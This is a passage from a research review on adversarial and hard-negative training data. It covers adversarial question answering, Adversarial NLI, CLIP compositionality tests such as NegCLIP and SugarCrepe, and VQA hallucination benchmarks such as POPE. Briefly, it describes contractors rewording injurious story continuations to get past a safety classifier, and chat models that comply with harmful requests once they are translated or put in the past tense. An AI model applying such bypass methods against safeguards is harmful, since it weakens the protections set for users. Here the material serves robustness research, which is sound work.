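Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set. The table shows results for RoBERTa fine-tuned on the sets from the BERT experiment. The scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. The three adversarial tests come from a 2020 project by Bartolo and colleagues, in which writers tried to fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The other rows come from 12 collections that a 2019 competition used to test models on unfamiliar sources.

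| Test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on a random sample of attempts | Trained on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Written to fool BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| DROP (numerical reasoning) | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
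| TextbookQA (school textbooks) | 35.6 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| SearchQA (search results) | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Average of all 12 collections | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

RoBERTa scored 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points higher on the adversarial tests after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. (The paper's text gives the last two gains as 9.3 and 6.2.) It scored lower on all of the 12 other collections except DROP, whose writers had also tried to fool a model.

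The losses were at least as clear for BERT. Training on ordinary questions gave it significantly better scores on nine of the 12 collections, by more than 10 points on six of them. Training on adversarial questions improved BERT and ELECTRA by only about 1 to 2 points on the tests aimed at BERT and RoBERTa, and both did worse on the test aimed at BiDAF, although their scores varied a lot from run to run. Only RoBERTa, which had the largest and most varied pretraining of the three, made the large gains shown in the table.

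Many developers would add adversarial questions to an existing training set instead of replacing it. Kaushik and colleagues tested this with the 23,100 examples they had first used to train the models under attack, which came from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. After training on these examples alone, RoBERTa averaged 46.6 over the 12 collections. Adding the ordinary questions raised the average to 47.7, but adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2. The questions that had fooled BERT again improved results on the adversarial tests, as expected, so the lower average was not simply due to a failure to learn from them.

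All the training questions had answers in their passages, so the experiment provides little evidence about over-rejection. Its closest test of sound cases used new questions from the ordinary group. RoBERTa scored 74.4 on these after training on ordinary questions and 67.9 after training on questions that had fooled BERT.

### Fooling the model and trying to fool it

The random sample of attempts separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. On the adversarial tests, RoBERTa did as well when trained on this sample as when trained on the successful questions. On the 12 other collections, it averaged 4.6 points higher with the sample than with the successful questions, and only 1.3 points lower than with ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that writing against a model may matter more than whether a question fools it.

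They do not establish why the questions that fooled BERT made worse training data. One possible reason is that selecting only those questions removes the ones BERT could already answer. If the removed questions include most of the typical examples, the remaining set has the same weakness as the mixtures discussed earlier that were made almost entirely of counterexamples.

Faulty questions could also be part of the reason. If a writer marks the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the question counts as a success, so mistakes should be more common among the successes than among all attempts. Only a fifth of the questions were checked, so some mistakes would remain. One successful question, "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", asks for two things, although the answer had to be a single phrase.

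### What the writers asked about

The bonus also affected what workers asked about. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample of attempts and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. Across the same three sets, "who" questions fell from 220 to 182 to 159, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 to 587. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at finding dates and names, and that workers who noticed this stopped asking for them.

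The researchers also sorted 100 questions from each set by type. Numerical reasoning appeared in 7 of the ordinary questions, 18 of the random attempts and 11 of the successful ones. This difference might partly explain why adversarial questions helped on DROP, but it is probably not the whole explanation. The questions written against ELECTRA involved numbers no more often than ordinary ones did, yet they raised RoBERTa's DROP score from 27.5 to 30.3 with the successful questions and to 34.1 with the random attempts. Samples of 100 are too small to be sure.

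A worker who finds one weakness in the model can earn more by using it again than by looking for another, so the resulting set of questions may be difficult but narrow. Kaushik and colleagues propose asking workers to edit existing questions until the model fails, which would keep the subjects closer to those of ordinary questions.

### Adversarial NLI: three rounds with stronger models

Two other projects, both in natural language inference, reached more favourable conclusions. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each worker a short text and a target label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither). The worker had to write a sentence that fitted the label, given the text, but that the model would label wrongly. Workers saw the model's probabilities after every attempt and continued until they fooled it or ran out of tries. At least two people had to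 agree on the label before an error counted as confirmed.

After each round, the researchers added the new examples to the training data and trained the next model for workers to attack. From the second round on, workers faced a RoBERTa model picked at random each time from a group, so that they would not just exploit the quirks of a single model.

| Round | Model under attack | New training examples | Attempts that produced a confirmed error | Average tries per confirmed error |
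|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 45,460 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 100,459 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

We can't credit the fall in the error rate after the first round to the adversarial examples alone, because the researchers also switched to a stronger model and gave it more ordinary data. The last two rounds give a cleaner comparison. The third round added harder sources such as news, fiction and court transcripts, but on Wikipedia texts alone the error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%.

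Nie and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size, replacing some of the ordinary examples from MNLI and SNLI, another large set of sentence pairs, with adversarial ones. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on examples from the first round, from 24.8% to 42.4% on the second and from 31.1% to 40.5% on the third. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI and SNLI examples barely changed, so the replacement did not cause the losses that Kaushik and colleagues saw. Training on the adversarial examples alone gave 83.5% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 92.6% when the ordinary data were included, though the adversarial-only training set was also much smaller.

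The improvement was uneven on separate tests of known weaknesses. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 and its score on one antonym test from 81.6 to 85.9. Its scores barely changed on a test with misleading negation and another with misleading word overlap. The writers had often relied on numbers, which featured in 38% of the fooling examples the researchers analysed from the first round and 32% of those from the second. The model appears to have improved at what the writers happened to attack, while keeping the shortcuts they attacked less.

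Nie and colleagues found that confirmed errors were much more useful for training than unconfirmed attempts, which seems to contradict the randomised study. But their adversarial test sets contain only confirmed errors, and Kaushik and colleagues found a small advantage of the same kind on a similar test. When the test consisted of new questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 49.2 after training on successful questions and 48.0 after training on the random sample. On a random sample of attempts, the scores were 64.9 and 70.3 respectively. So whether successful questions look like better training data depends partly on whether the test contains only successful questions.

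### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three rounds may be too few for writers to get past the most obvious weaknesses. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, from books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote sentences that did or did not follow from a passage. One group worked without a model, another against a RoBERTa model that never changed, and a third against one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, or 11,000 in total, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers.

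The main test had about 1,000 new sentences on the same ten passages. Researchers wrote them to be difficult and varied but did not try them on a model. For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences did best. By the twentieth round, the model trained on sentences written against the changing model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary sentences. Humans scored 93.2%. Sentences written against the unchanging model were also better training data than ordinary sentences, but not as good as those written against the changing model.

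The advantage was smaller with a newer model, ALBERT. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary sentences, 84.6% with those written to fool the unchanging model and 85.8% with those written to fool the changing one. Each adversarial sentence also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial sentences better value, because accuracy with ordinary sentences soon levelled off.

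They attribute the result to more varied and complex sentences with fewer accidental cues to the label. Sentences written against the changing model averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for ordinary ones, and repeated one another less. A model that saw only the sentence, without the passage, guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time in the data from the changing model, compared with 75.4% in the ordinary data.

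### Rounds, diversity or the test set

The number of rounds explains some of the disagreement. Kaushik and colleagues ran one round, and ordinary data still gave better results in the first four rounds of Wallace and colleagues' longer experiment. But more rounds also meant more examples per passage. After 20 rounds, Wallace and colleagues had about 700 examples on each of their ten passages, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three on each of several thousand. Questions written to fool an unchanging model also beat ordinary data in the end, so part of the advantage must come from something other than retraining.

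The effect of diversity is harder to assess, because none of the three studies varied diversity alone. The questions written to fool BERT were narrower than ordinary questions, at least in their opening words, and the sentences from the 20-round experiment were more varied, which fits the idea that diversity matters. But sentences written against the unchanging model resembled one another slightly more than ordinary sentences did, and they were still better for training, possibly because their weaker accidental cues mattered more than diversity.

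The choice of test best explains why the two studies' results differ. Wallace and colleagues also tested their final models on the HANS sentences and on MNLI examples from unfamiliar sources. There, the models trained on the three kinds of data were all about as accurate as the starting model. Twenty rounds had improved performance on the ten passages but not on new texts, where Kaushik and colleagues found most of their losses.

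The randomised study found losses on new texts while the 20-round study found no change, and differences in training data may explain why. The training sets in the inference studies included attempts that did not fool the model, and their models also learned from large ordinary data sets. The closest match in the randomised study is RoBERTa trained on Natural Questions plus the random sample of attempts. It averaged 47.0 over the 12 collections, against 47.7 with ordinary questions added instead. On average, most of the loss disappears when the training data are more like those in the inference studies.

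The evidence therefore supports using adversarial questions as a supplement when a developer expects similar questions later, and keeping the failed attempts along with the successes. It gives little reason to expect better performance on unfamiliar sources. Many rounds over thousands of passages might give a different result, but none of these experiments tried that.

### Failures that remain, and newer models

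In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on repeated attacks could nearly eliminate one kind of failure. They trained a classifier to reject story continuations that injure a character, then retrained it on injurious continuations that people had written or reworded to get past it. The average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with an editing tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Contractors still found failures, and researchers who used other strategies found more blatant ones. On ordinary continuations, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, both before and after the adversarial training. The training therefore did not increase over-rejection of ordinary harmless continuations, but few of these would have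 been written to look injurious.

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the randomised comparison on current language models. Two recent papers deal with related problems. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used a language model to write the altered examples. After a model was trained on such examples, its average error rate across six kinds of change fell from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original contrast set, but only from 15.0% to 12.1% on a new one. These figures compare a model before and after training, so they do not show whether the same number of ordinary examples would have helped as much.

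*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that small, fixed training sets cannot cover the variety of ordinary language, so chat models trained to refuse harmful requests may still comply when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. It proposes using a generative model to supply a wide range of harmful requests for training. This addresses the narrowness that Kaushik and colleagues saw in their workers' questions, but it does not test whether people produce better training data when they try to fool a model. The randomised evidence on that question still comes from models older than today's chat assistants, and the large differences between BERT and RoBERTa make it risky to assume that the same numbers would hold now.

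## Matching images to captions: training on nearly correct captions

A caption can name everything in a picture and still be wrong. "The grass is eating the horse" has the same words as "The horse is eating the grass", so a model that checks only which things a caption mentions will accept both. Researchers have tried to correct this by training on hard negatives, here captions made wrong by swapping or replacing a word or phrase.

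Most of the experiments use CLIP, a model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million pictures paired with text. CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture, unlike models that write answers to questions about pictures.

### Why random wrong captions are easy to reject

CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. The similarity between a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their two lists, multiplied by a scale factor. In training, the model receives a batch of *N* pictures with their captions and computes the similarity *s*(*i*, *j*) of every picture *i* to every caption *j*. Its loss for matching pictures to captions is

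L_image = −(1/*N*) Σ_i log2 [ e^*s*(*i*,*i*) / Σ_j e^*s*(*i*,*j*) ].

A second loss, L_text, does the same for matching captions to pictures, and training reduces the average of the two. (CLIP uses natural logarithms, which changes only the units.) The combined loss is contrastive because a matching pair only has to score higher than the other pairs in the batch.

Suppose a batch has three pictures and is scored by a model that ignores word order. The model gives a similarity of 6 when the picture contains the things the caption names and 0 when it doesn't. The last column shows a hard negative that an ordinary batch would not contain.

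| Picture | "The horse is eating the grass" | "The dog is behind the tree" | "The woman is holding a fork" | "The grass is eating the horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse eating grass | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Dog behind a tree | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman holding a fork | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Guessing evenly among the three ordinary captions gives a loss of 1.58 bits per picture. This model's loss is only 0.007 bits, so learning word order could not reduce it much further. Adding the hard negative raises the loss on the horse picture to about 1 bit, because the model can't distinguish that caption from the correct one.

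Real batches are much larger, but they rarely contain two captions with the same words in a different arrangement. The shortage is worst for relations. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* that a batch is more likely to contain the same object twice with different attributes than the same two objects in different relations.

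### Testing with swapped words

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) first checked whether models need word order to do well on standard tests, in which a model has to find a picture's caption among thousands of others. The researchers shuffled all the words in each caption of COCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures. BLIP, another image-text model, ranked a correct caption first for 81% of pictures with the original captions and 69% with the shuffled ones. CLIP fell from 50% to 34%. The paper calls such losses marginal, which understates CLIP's, but the models could clearly do much of the task without word order.

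The researchers then built a test called ARO, in which a model chooses between a correct caption and a rearranged one. It has 23,937 cases about relations, such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog", and 28,748 about attributes, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP scored 59% on relations and 62% on attributes, where guessing would give 50%. In two other tests, the model chose between a full caption and four scrambled versions of it, so guessing would give 20%.

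### How NegCLIP adds hard negatives

To make a better training set, Yuksekgonul and colleagues started with the COCO captions and added two kinds of difficult material.

1. A program finds two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases in a caption and swaps them. It makes up to five wrong captions this way, and training uses one of them at random in each pass through the data. The researchers dropped captions that had nothing to swap.
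2. For each picture, the program finds the three most similar pictures in the collection. Training adds one of them to the batch, together with its right caption and a wrong one.

The wrong captions enter only the loss for matching pictures to captions. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) gives the new loss in a form equivalent to

L_image = −(1/*N*) Σ_i log2 [ e^*s*(*i*,*i*) / (Σ_j e^*s*(*i*,*j*) + Σ_j e^*s*(*i*,*j*′)) ],

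where *j*′ is the altered version of caption *j*. L_text has no such term, because no picture matches an altered caption.

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on this material and called the result NegCLIP. As a control, they also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO without hard negatives. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except in the two COCO retrieval rows, which show how often a correct match ranked first, also as a percentage.

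| Test | CLIP | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Scrambled captions, COCO | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Scrambled captions, Flickr30k | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| Finding the caption, COCO | 50 | 59 | 56 |
| Finding the picture, COCO | 30 | 42 | 41 |
| Naming the object, ImageNet | 75 | 74 | 72 |

Fine-tuning without hard negatives made the model better at finding captions and worse at rejecting scrambled ones. The training captions were typical examples, which a model can match to images while ignoring word order. NegCLIP gained on all four order-sensitive tests and lost at most 3 points compared with the control on the other three.

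The relations score hides large differences because it weights every relation equally, regardless of how many cases each has. The table shows five of the 48 relations.

| Relation | Cases | CLIP | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 949 | 47 | 88 | 99 |
| on | 1,684 | 52 | 58 | 86 |
| in front of | 588 | 54 | 70 | 75 |
| behind | 574 | 56 | 34 | 29 |
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

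"To the left of" and "to the right of" together make up almost two thirds of the cases, and NegCLIP still performed at about chance on both. Swapping the objects in these captions usually gives an equally sensible sentence, so the model has to use the picture. By contrast, a model could reject a caption that says a shirt is wearing a man without seeing the picture. The opposite results for "in front of" and "behind" also seem to come from a shortcut. A model that scores captions higher when they name the more prominent object first, whatever the preposition, would tend to do well on one and badly on the other.

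### SugarCrepe: wrong captions that read oddly

A model can learn to reject an altered caption in two ways. It can compare the arrangement of the words with the picture, or it can recognize altered captions from their text alone and give them low similarity to every picture. The loss doesn't penalize the second way if altered captions are always wrong.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that a model could do well on the existing tests without seeing the images. One of the wrong captions, for example, was "Green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". They tried two text-only models on ARO and two similar tests, CREPE and VL-CheckList. One model, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other judges grammar. Each chose the caption it scored highest. On nine of the ten tasks, a text-only model beat all 17 versions of CLIP that the researchers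 tried. Vera got 83% on ARO's attribute cases, where the best CLIP model got 63% and NegCLIP had scored 71%. The grammar model got 74% on the scrambled COCO captions, compared with 45% for the best CLIP model.

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement test, SugarCrepe, in three stages.

1. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions by replacing, swapping or adding an object, attribute or relation, with instructions to keep the sentence grammatical and sensible.
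2. People removed captions that still fitted the picture. Replacing "child" with "girl", for example, may leave a caption true.
3. A program calculated how much more plausible and how much more grammatical each right caption was than its wrong partner. It placed every pair on a 100 × 100 grid according to these two differences. For each square and the square opposite it across the centre, it then discarded pairs at random from the fuller one until both held the same number.

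After the third stage, 7,512 examples remained. Both text-only models, which prefer the more plausible or more grammatical caption, scored about 50% on these, no better than chance. ChatGPT also wrote better sentences than the older method. From "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", the older method made "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant", while ChatGPT made "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman".

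To compare the tests fairly, the researchers also applied the older methods to COCO captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP with different kinds of hard negatives and tested it on both sets.

| Fine-tuning data | Older test, replaced | Older test, swapped | SugarCrepe, replaced | SugarCrepe, swapped | SugarCrepe, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 75.7 | 71.6 | 80.8 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
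| COCO without hard negatives | 77.1 | 68.8 | 84.8 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| With replaced words | 94.5 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| With swapped words | 82.9 | 94.5 | 85.5 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Humans | 95.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

Compared with fine-tuning without hard negatives, training on replaced words raised the score for replaced words by 17.4 points on the older test and 3.5 points on SugarCrepe. For swapped words, the gain fell from 25.7 points to 5.4. About a fifth of each gain remained on SugarCrepe, where the wrong captions no longer read oddly. Fine-tuning on COCO alone raised SugarCrepe scores more than the hard negatives did, but SugarCrepe is built from COCO, so familiarity with its caption style may have helped.

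The remaining gains partly transferred to other kinds of caption errors. Training on replaced words improved the SugarCrepe scores for swapped and added words by 4.1 and 4.6 points, about as much as it improved the score for replaced words. Training on swapped words improved the scores for the other two kinds by only about 1 point each.

The shortcut is clearest with hard negatives made by inserting "no" or "not". Training on them raised the score on older captions of the same kind from 61.2 to 99.5 and changed no other score by much more than a point. The model could get nearly everything right by rejecting any caption that contained either word. SugarCrepe leaves out negation for this reason.

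Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that a test balanced for plausibility and grammar may still contain other accidental cues. Training sets can also be balanced in this way. In *HNC* (2026), a program takes the replacement word from elsewhere in the same scene and chooses replacements so that concepts occur together about as often in the wrong captions as in the right ones. This should make it hard to identify the wrong captions from their wording alone.

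### Correct captions that models reject

SugarCrepe improves the misleading cases but has no sound cases that look like them. Kamath and colleagues added hard positives, which are captions with a small change that leaves them correct. In "cutting board next to pan", replacing "next to" with "near" gives the correct rewording, and replacing it with "far from" gives the wrong caption. The correct rewording of "the crouched cat and the open door" is "the open door and the crouched cat". The test has 27,443 rewordings with a replaced word or phrase and 28,748 with a changed order. Human annotators ranked the captions correctly in 97% to 100% of the examples they checked.

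A model passes on a picture when it scores both correct captions, the original and the rewording, above the wrong one. Its accuracy on the original captions minus its pass rate is the share of pictures where it scored the original above the wrong caption but the rewording below it. Dividing that share by its accuracy on the original captions gives the rejection rate in the last column below. All figures are for replaced words.

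| Model | Original caption above wrong one | Both correct captions above wrong one | Rewording rejected when original accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 24% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 24% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 42% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 44% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 25% |
| Kamath and colleagues, with correct rewordings | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16% |
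| Random ranking | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33% |

SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on captions with replaced words. DAC-LLM scored highest on the original captions, but when it accepted one of them, it rejected that caption's correct rewording 44% of the time, more often than a random ranking would.

Hard negatives did not always have this effect. NegCLIP, which had trained on swaps, had the same rejection rate as CLIP for replaced words. With changed word order, the rates were 18% for CLIP, 20% for NegCLIP and 15% for both SVLC and DAC-LLM. Kamath and colleagues use a slightly different measure, brittleness, which counts every picture where exactly one of the two correct captions beats the wrong one. Models that other researchers had trained on hard negatives were more brittle than CLIP in 10 of 14 comparisons.

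Their explanation is that every altered caption in such training is wrong, so the model only needs to detect that a caption was altered. DAC-LLM's average scores fit this. It scored correct rewordings (0.131) about as low as wrong captions (0.134), and both below original captions (0.160). CLIP's averages were 0.229, 0.226 and 0.234. Because DAC-LLM scores original captions lower than CLIP does, it could cause trouble for developers who use a fixed score to filter pictures from the web.

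Some of the rewordings are unusual English, such as "ebony socks" for "black socks" and "ingesting woman" for "eating woman". A model might score these lower because the words are rare in captions, which weakens this evidence a little. But CLIP rejected far fewer of the same rewordings than DAC-LLM did, so rare words can't explain the whole effect.

### Adding correct rewordings to the training data

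Kamath and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 reword the 591,753 captions in COCO's training set without changing their meaning. They fine-tuned CLIP on each original caption with one rewording and one hard negative. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this lowered the rejection rate from 25% to 16% for replaced words and from 19% to 17% for changed order. But accuracy on the original captions, which researchers usually report, fell by 4.9 points for replaced words and 1.1 points for changed order.

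Including both kinds of caption mattered more than the balance between them. The researchers varied the weight of the hard negatives in the loss and kept the weight of the rewordings constant. The figures are again for replaced words.

| Weight of hard negatives | Original caption above wrong one | Both correct captions above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rewordings only) | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 55.5% |
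| 0.5 | 67.3% | 56.9% |
| 0.75 | 68.2% | 57.6% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% |

A model trained on rewordings without hard negatives can learn the opposite shortcut, that changes to a caption never matter. Including hard negatives at a quarter of their full weight removed most of this problem.

Training on rewordings of one kind did little to stop the model from rejecting correct captions of the other kind. When both the hard negatives and the rewordings contained only replaced words, the model rejected 20% of correct captions with a changed order, compared with 19% for an earlier model trained on replaced words without any rewordings. A developer who wants to prevent over-rejection would therefore need sound cases for each kind of change. Even for replaced words, rewordings helped more with attributes than with relations, possibly because Llama 2 mostly replaced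 nouns and adjectives. Generating extra rewordings of relations did not noticeably help.

Freely rewritten captions are a poor substitute. SVLC's developers also trained a version with full paraphrases, and its accuracy on original captions fell from 76.6% to 64.3% for replaced words. Kamath and colleagues write that the paraphrases increased oversensitivity, but in their figures brittleness rose from 20.8% to 22.8% for changed order and fell from 39.9% to 29.8% for replaced words. They think that paraphrases differ too much from the originals to teach a model which small changes matter.

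To measure general ability, they tested whether the models could still name objects in ImageNet pictures. CLIP scored 63.3% before fine-tuning and 53.2% after fine-tuning on COCO alone. Fine-tuning with hard negatives gave 50.4%, and fine-tuning with both hard negatives and rewordings gave 49.9%. Most of the loss therefore came from fine-tuning on a narrow set of pictures, not from the altered captions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues saw a much smaller loss, from 75% to 72%, but the two studies report different scores for the same original model, so they probably ran the ImageNet test differently.

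### Larger and newer models

Larger versions of CLIP did not solve the problem. The largest model that Hsieh and colleagues tested, with about 2.5 billion parameters, scored 62% on SugarCrepe's swapped objects and 75% on its swapped attributes. Humans scored 99% and 100%. Kamath and colleagues found no clear benefit from size on their test either. X-VLM, a model with a different design, did much better, ranking both correct captions first for 85% of the pictures in the changed-order test. But its training data included captions from the collection used for that test, so the data may have included some of the answers.

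More recent methods keep the hard negatives but change other parts of the training. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines pictures and gives each combination four correct captions and one wrong caption made from the same words. Its program may swap words of any type and in any position, to avoid fitting the model to a particular test. The correct captions are varied descriptions of the pictures, so Kamath and colleagues' results with paraphrases are a reason to test this method on minimal rewordings too. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* still uses NegCLIP's loss as one part of its method.

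*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) suggests that the fault is in how CLIP compares pictures and text. If the text network already represents how words are arranged, hard negatives may mainly need to teach the model to use that information in the comparison. This would resemble the grammar experiments described earlier, where a few counterexamples were enough for models that had learned the right feature in pretraining.

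*CXR-Retrieve* (2026) describes a model that finds chest X-rays from written queries and still often failed, despite being trained with a loss that includes hard negatives. On a strict test of queries about findings that a report had ruled out, its first result was right 12.6% of the time, up from 5.1% for the model it started from. Only 1.6% of its top five results directly contradicted the query, so most errors were not simple reversals of meaning.

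These figures do not show whether the newest general image-text models still fail, because the detailed results above come from models released by 2024 and the X-ray task is unusually hard. Researchers were still investigating the causes of such failures in September 2026. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to suggest plausible but wrong objects, attributes and relations separately, and discarded any caption that did not yield enough valid wrong versions. This design can show which kind of change a model misses.

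## Answering questions about images: absent objects and unexpected pictures

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question and has to give the answer. Early models could often do this without using the picture. In VQA, a widely used data set, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and always answering yes scored 87% on those that began "Do you see a". To prevent such guessing, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, turned most of the questions into contrast pairs. They gave workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and asked them to choose one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer for both, so it can be right about at most one. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions,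 and about 9% of the new pictures had the same answer as the old ones.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, for one model that receives only the question and two that also receive the picture. MCB won the 2016 VQA competition.

| Model | Original training data, original test | Original training data, paired test | Same amount of paired training data, paired test | All paired training data, paired test |
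|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Models trained on the original data scored 6 to 7 points lower on the pairs. Training on the same amount of paired data recovered less than 2 points. Using all the paired data, about twice as much, recovered around 3 more for the models that saw the picture. With the amount of data held constant, the MCB model improved from 70.4% to 74.9% on yes/no questions and by 3 points on questions about numbers, but it did not improve on other questions.

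After training on paired data, HieCoAtt answered correctly for both pictures in 17.7% of pairs, up from 13.5%. The paired data made it use the picture more often, but it still gave the same answer to both pictures in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%. Goyal and colleagues did not test the retrained models on the original questions, so we don't know how much accuracy they lost, if any, on questions where guessing had worked.

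### How positive questions teach a model to say yes

People wrote the VQA questions while looking at the pictures, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. The same imbalance appeared again in 2023, when developers connected image networks to large language models and fine-tuned them on instructions about pictures. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* that most of these models had been trained only on positive instructions, which ask about things that are in the picture.

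If the right answer to every training question that begins "Is there a" is yes, a model can reduce its loss on these questions to zero by learning to answer yes after those words, and checking the picture would not reduce it any further.

A test called POPE measures the result. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, took 500 COCO photographs and asked six questions about each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object in the photograph and half name an absent one. There are three versions, which differ only in how a program chooses the absent objects:

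- The random version draws them from all the objects that are not in the photograph.
- The popular version uses the objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- The adversarial version uses the objects that most often appear together with those in the photograph, although nobody selected them to fool a particular model.

POPE's main score is also called F1, but it has nothing to do with the word overlap used in reading comprehension. It combines precision, the share of yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of present objects that get a yes:

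F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that always says yes has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67, while a model that always says no has an F1 of zero, even though it is right just as often. Because F1 favors answering yes, it is more informative to look separately at how often a model says yes when the object is present and when it is absent.

Three of the five models tested, including an early version of LLaVA, answered yes to at least 95% of all questions in every version of the test. InstructBLIP did best, answering yes for about 94% of the objects that were present. Its published scores imply that it also answered yes for 16% of the absent objects in the random version, 31% in the popular version and 45% in the adversarial version. It therefore used the picture, but partly to judge which objects would usually be there.

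### Adding instructions about things that are not there

Liu and colleagues built LRV-Instruction, a training set of 400,000 instructions, some of them negative. GPT-4 wrote the instructions without seeing any pictures. For most, it worked from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have described and located about 21 regions of each picture. There are three kinds of negative instruction. Some mention an object or activity that isn't in the picture, such as a hot-air balloon. Others misdescribe something that is there, such as a woman's clothes. The third kind changes a fact, such as a name, date or event, and draws on the captions of news photographs and charts. Each negative instruction comes with an answer that points out the error.

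The answers were not always right. Experts who checked 500 examples judged 85% of the answers acceptable.

Liu and colleagues varied the ratio of positive to negative instructions and found that equal numbers worked best, at least on a test with the same kinds of negative instructions as the training data. The test used yes/no questions. With two positive instructions for each negative one, the model got 95% of the positive questions right but only a little more than half of the negative ones. With equal numbers, it got 92% of the positive questions and more than 80% of the negative ones right. With two negatives for each positive, the positive score fell to 87% and the negative score stayed in the eighties. A model trained only on negatives got 10% of the positive questions right, so it had learned the opposite shortcut of rejecting nearly everything.

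They also replaced one part of the fine-tuning data of a model called mPLUG-Owl with LRV-Instruction. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Original mPLUG-Owl | With LRV-Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| MME, positive questions | 62 | 69 |
| MME, negative questions | 55 | 78 |
| GQA (ordinary questions about pictures) | 41 | 64 |
| POPE, random | 52 | 86 |
| POPE, popular | 57 | 73 |
| POPE, adversarial | 60 | 65 |

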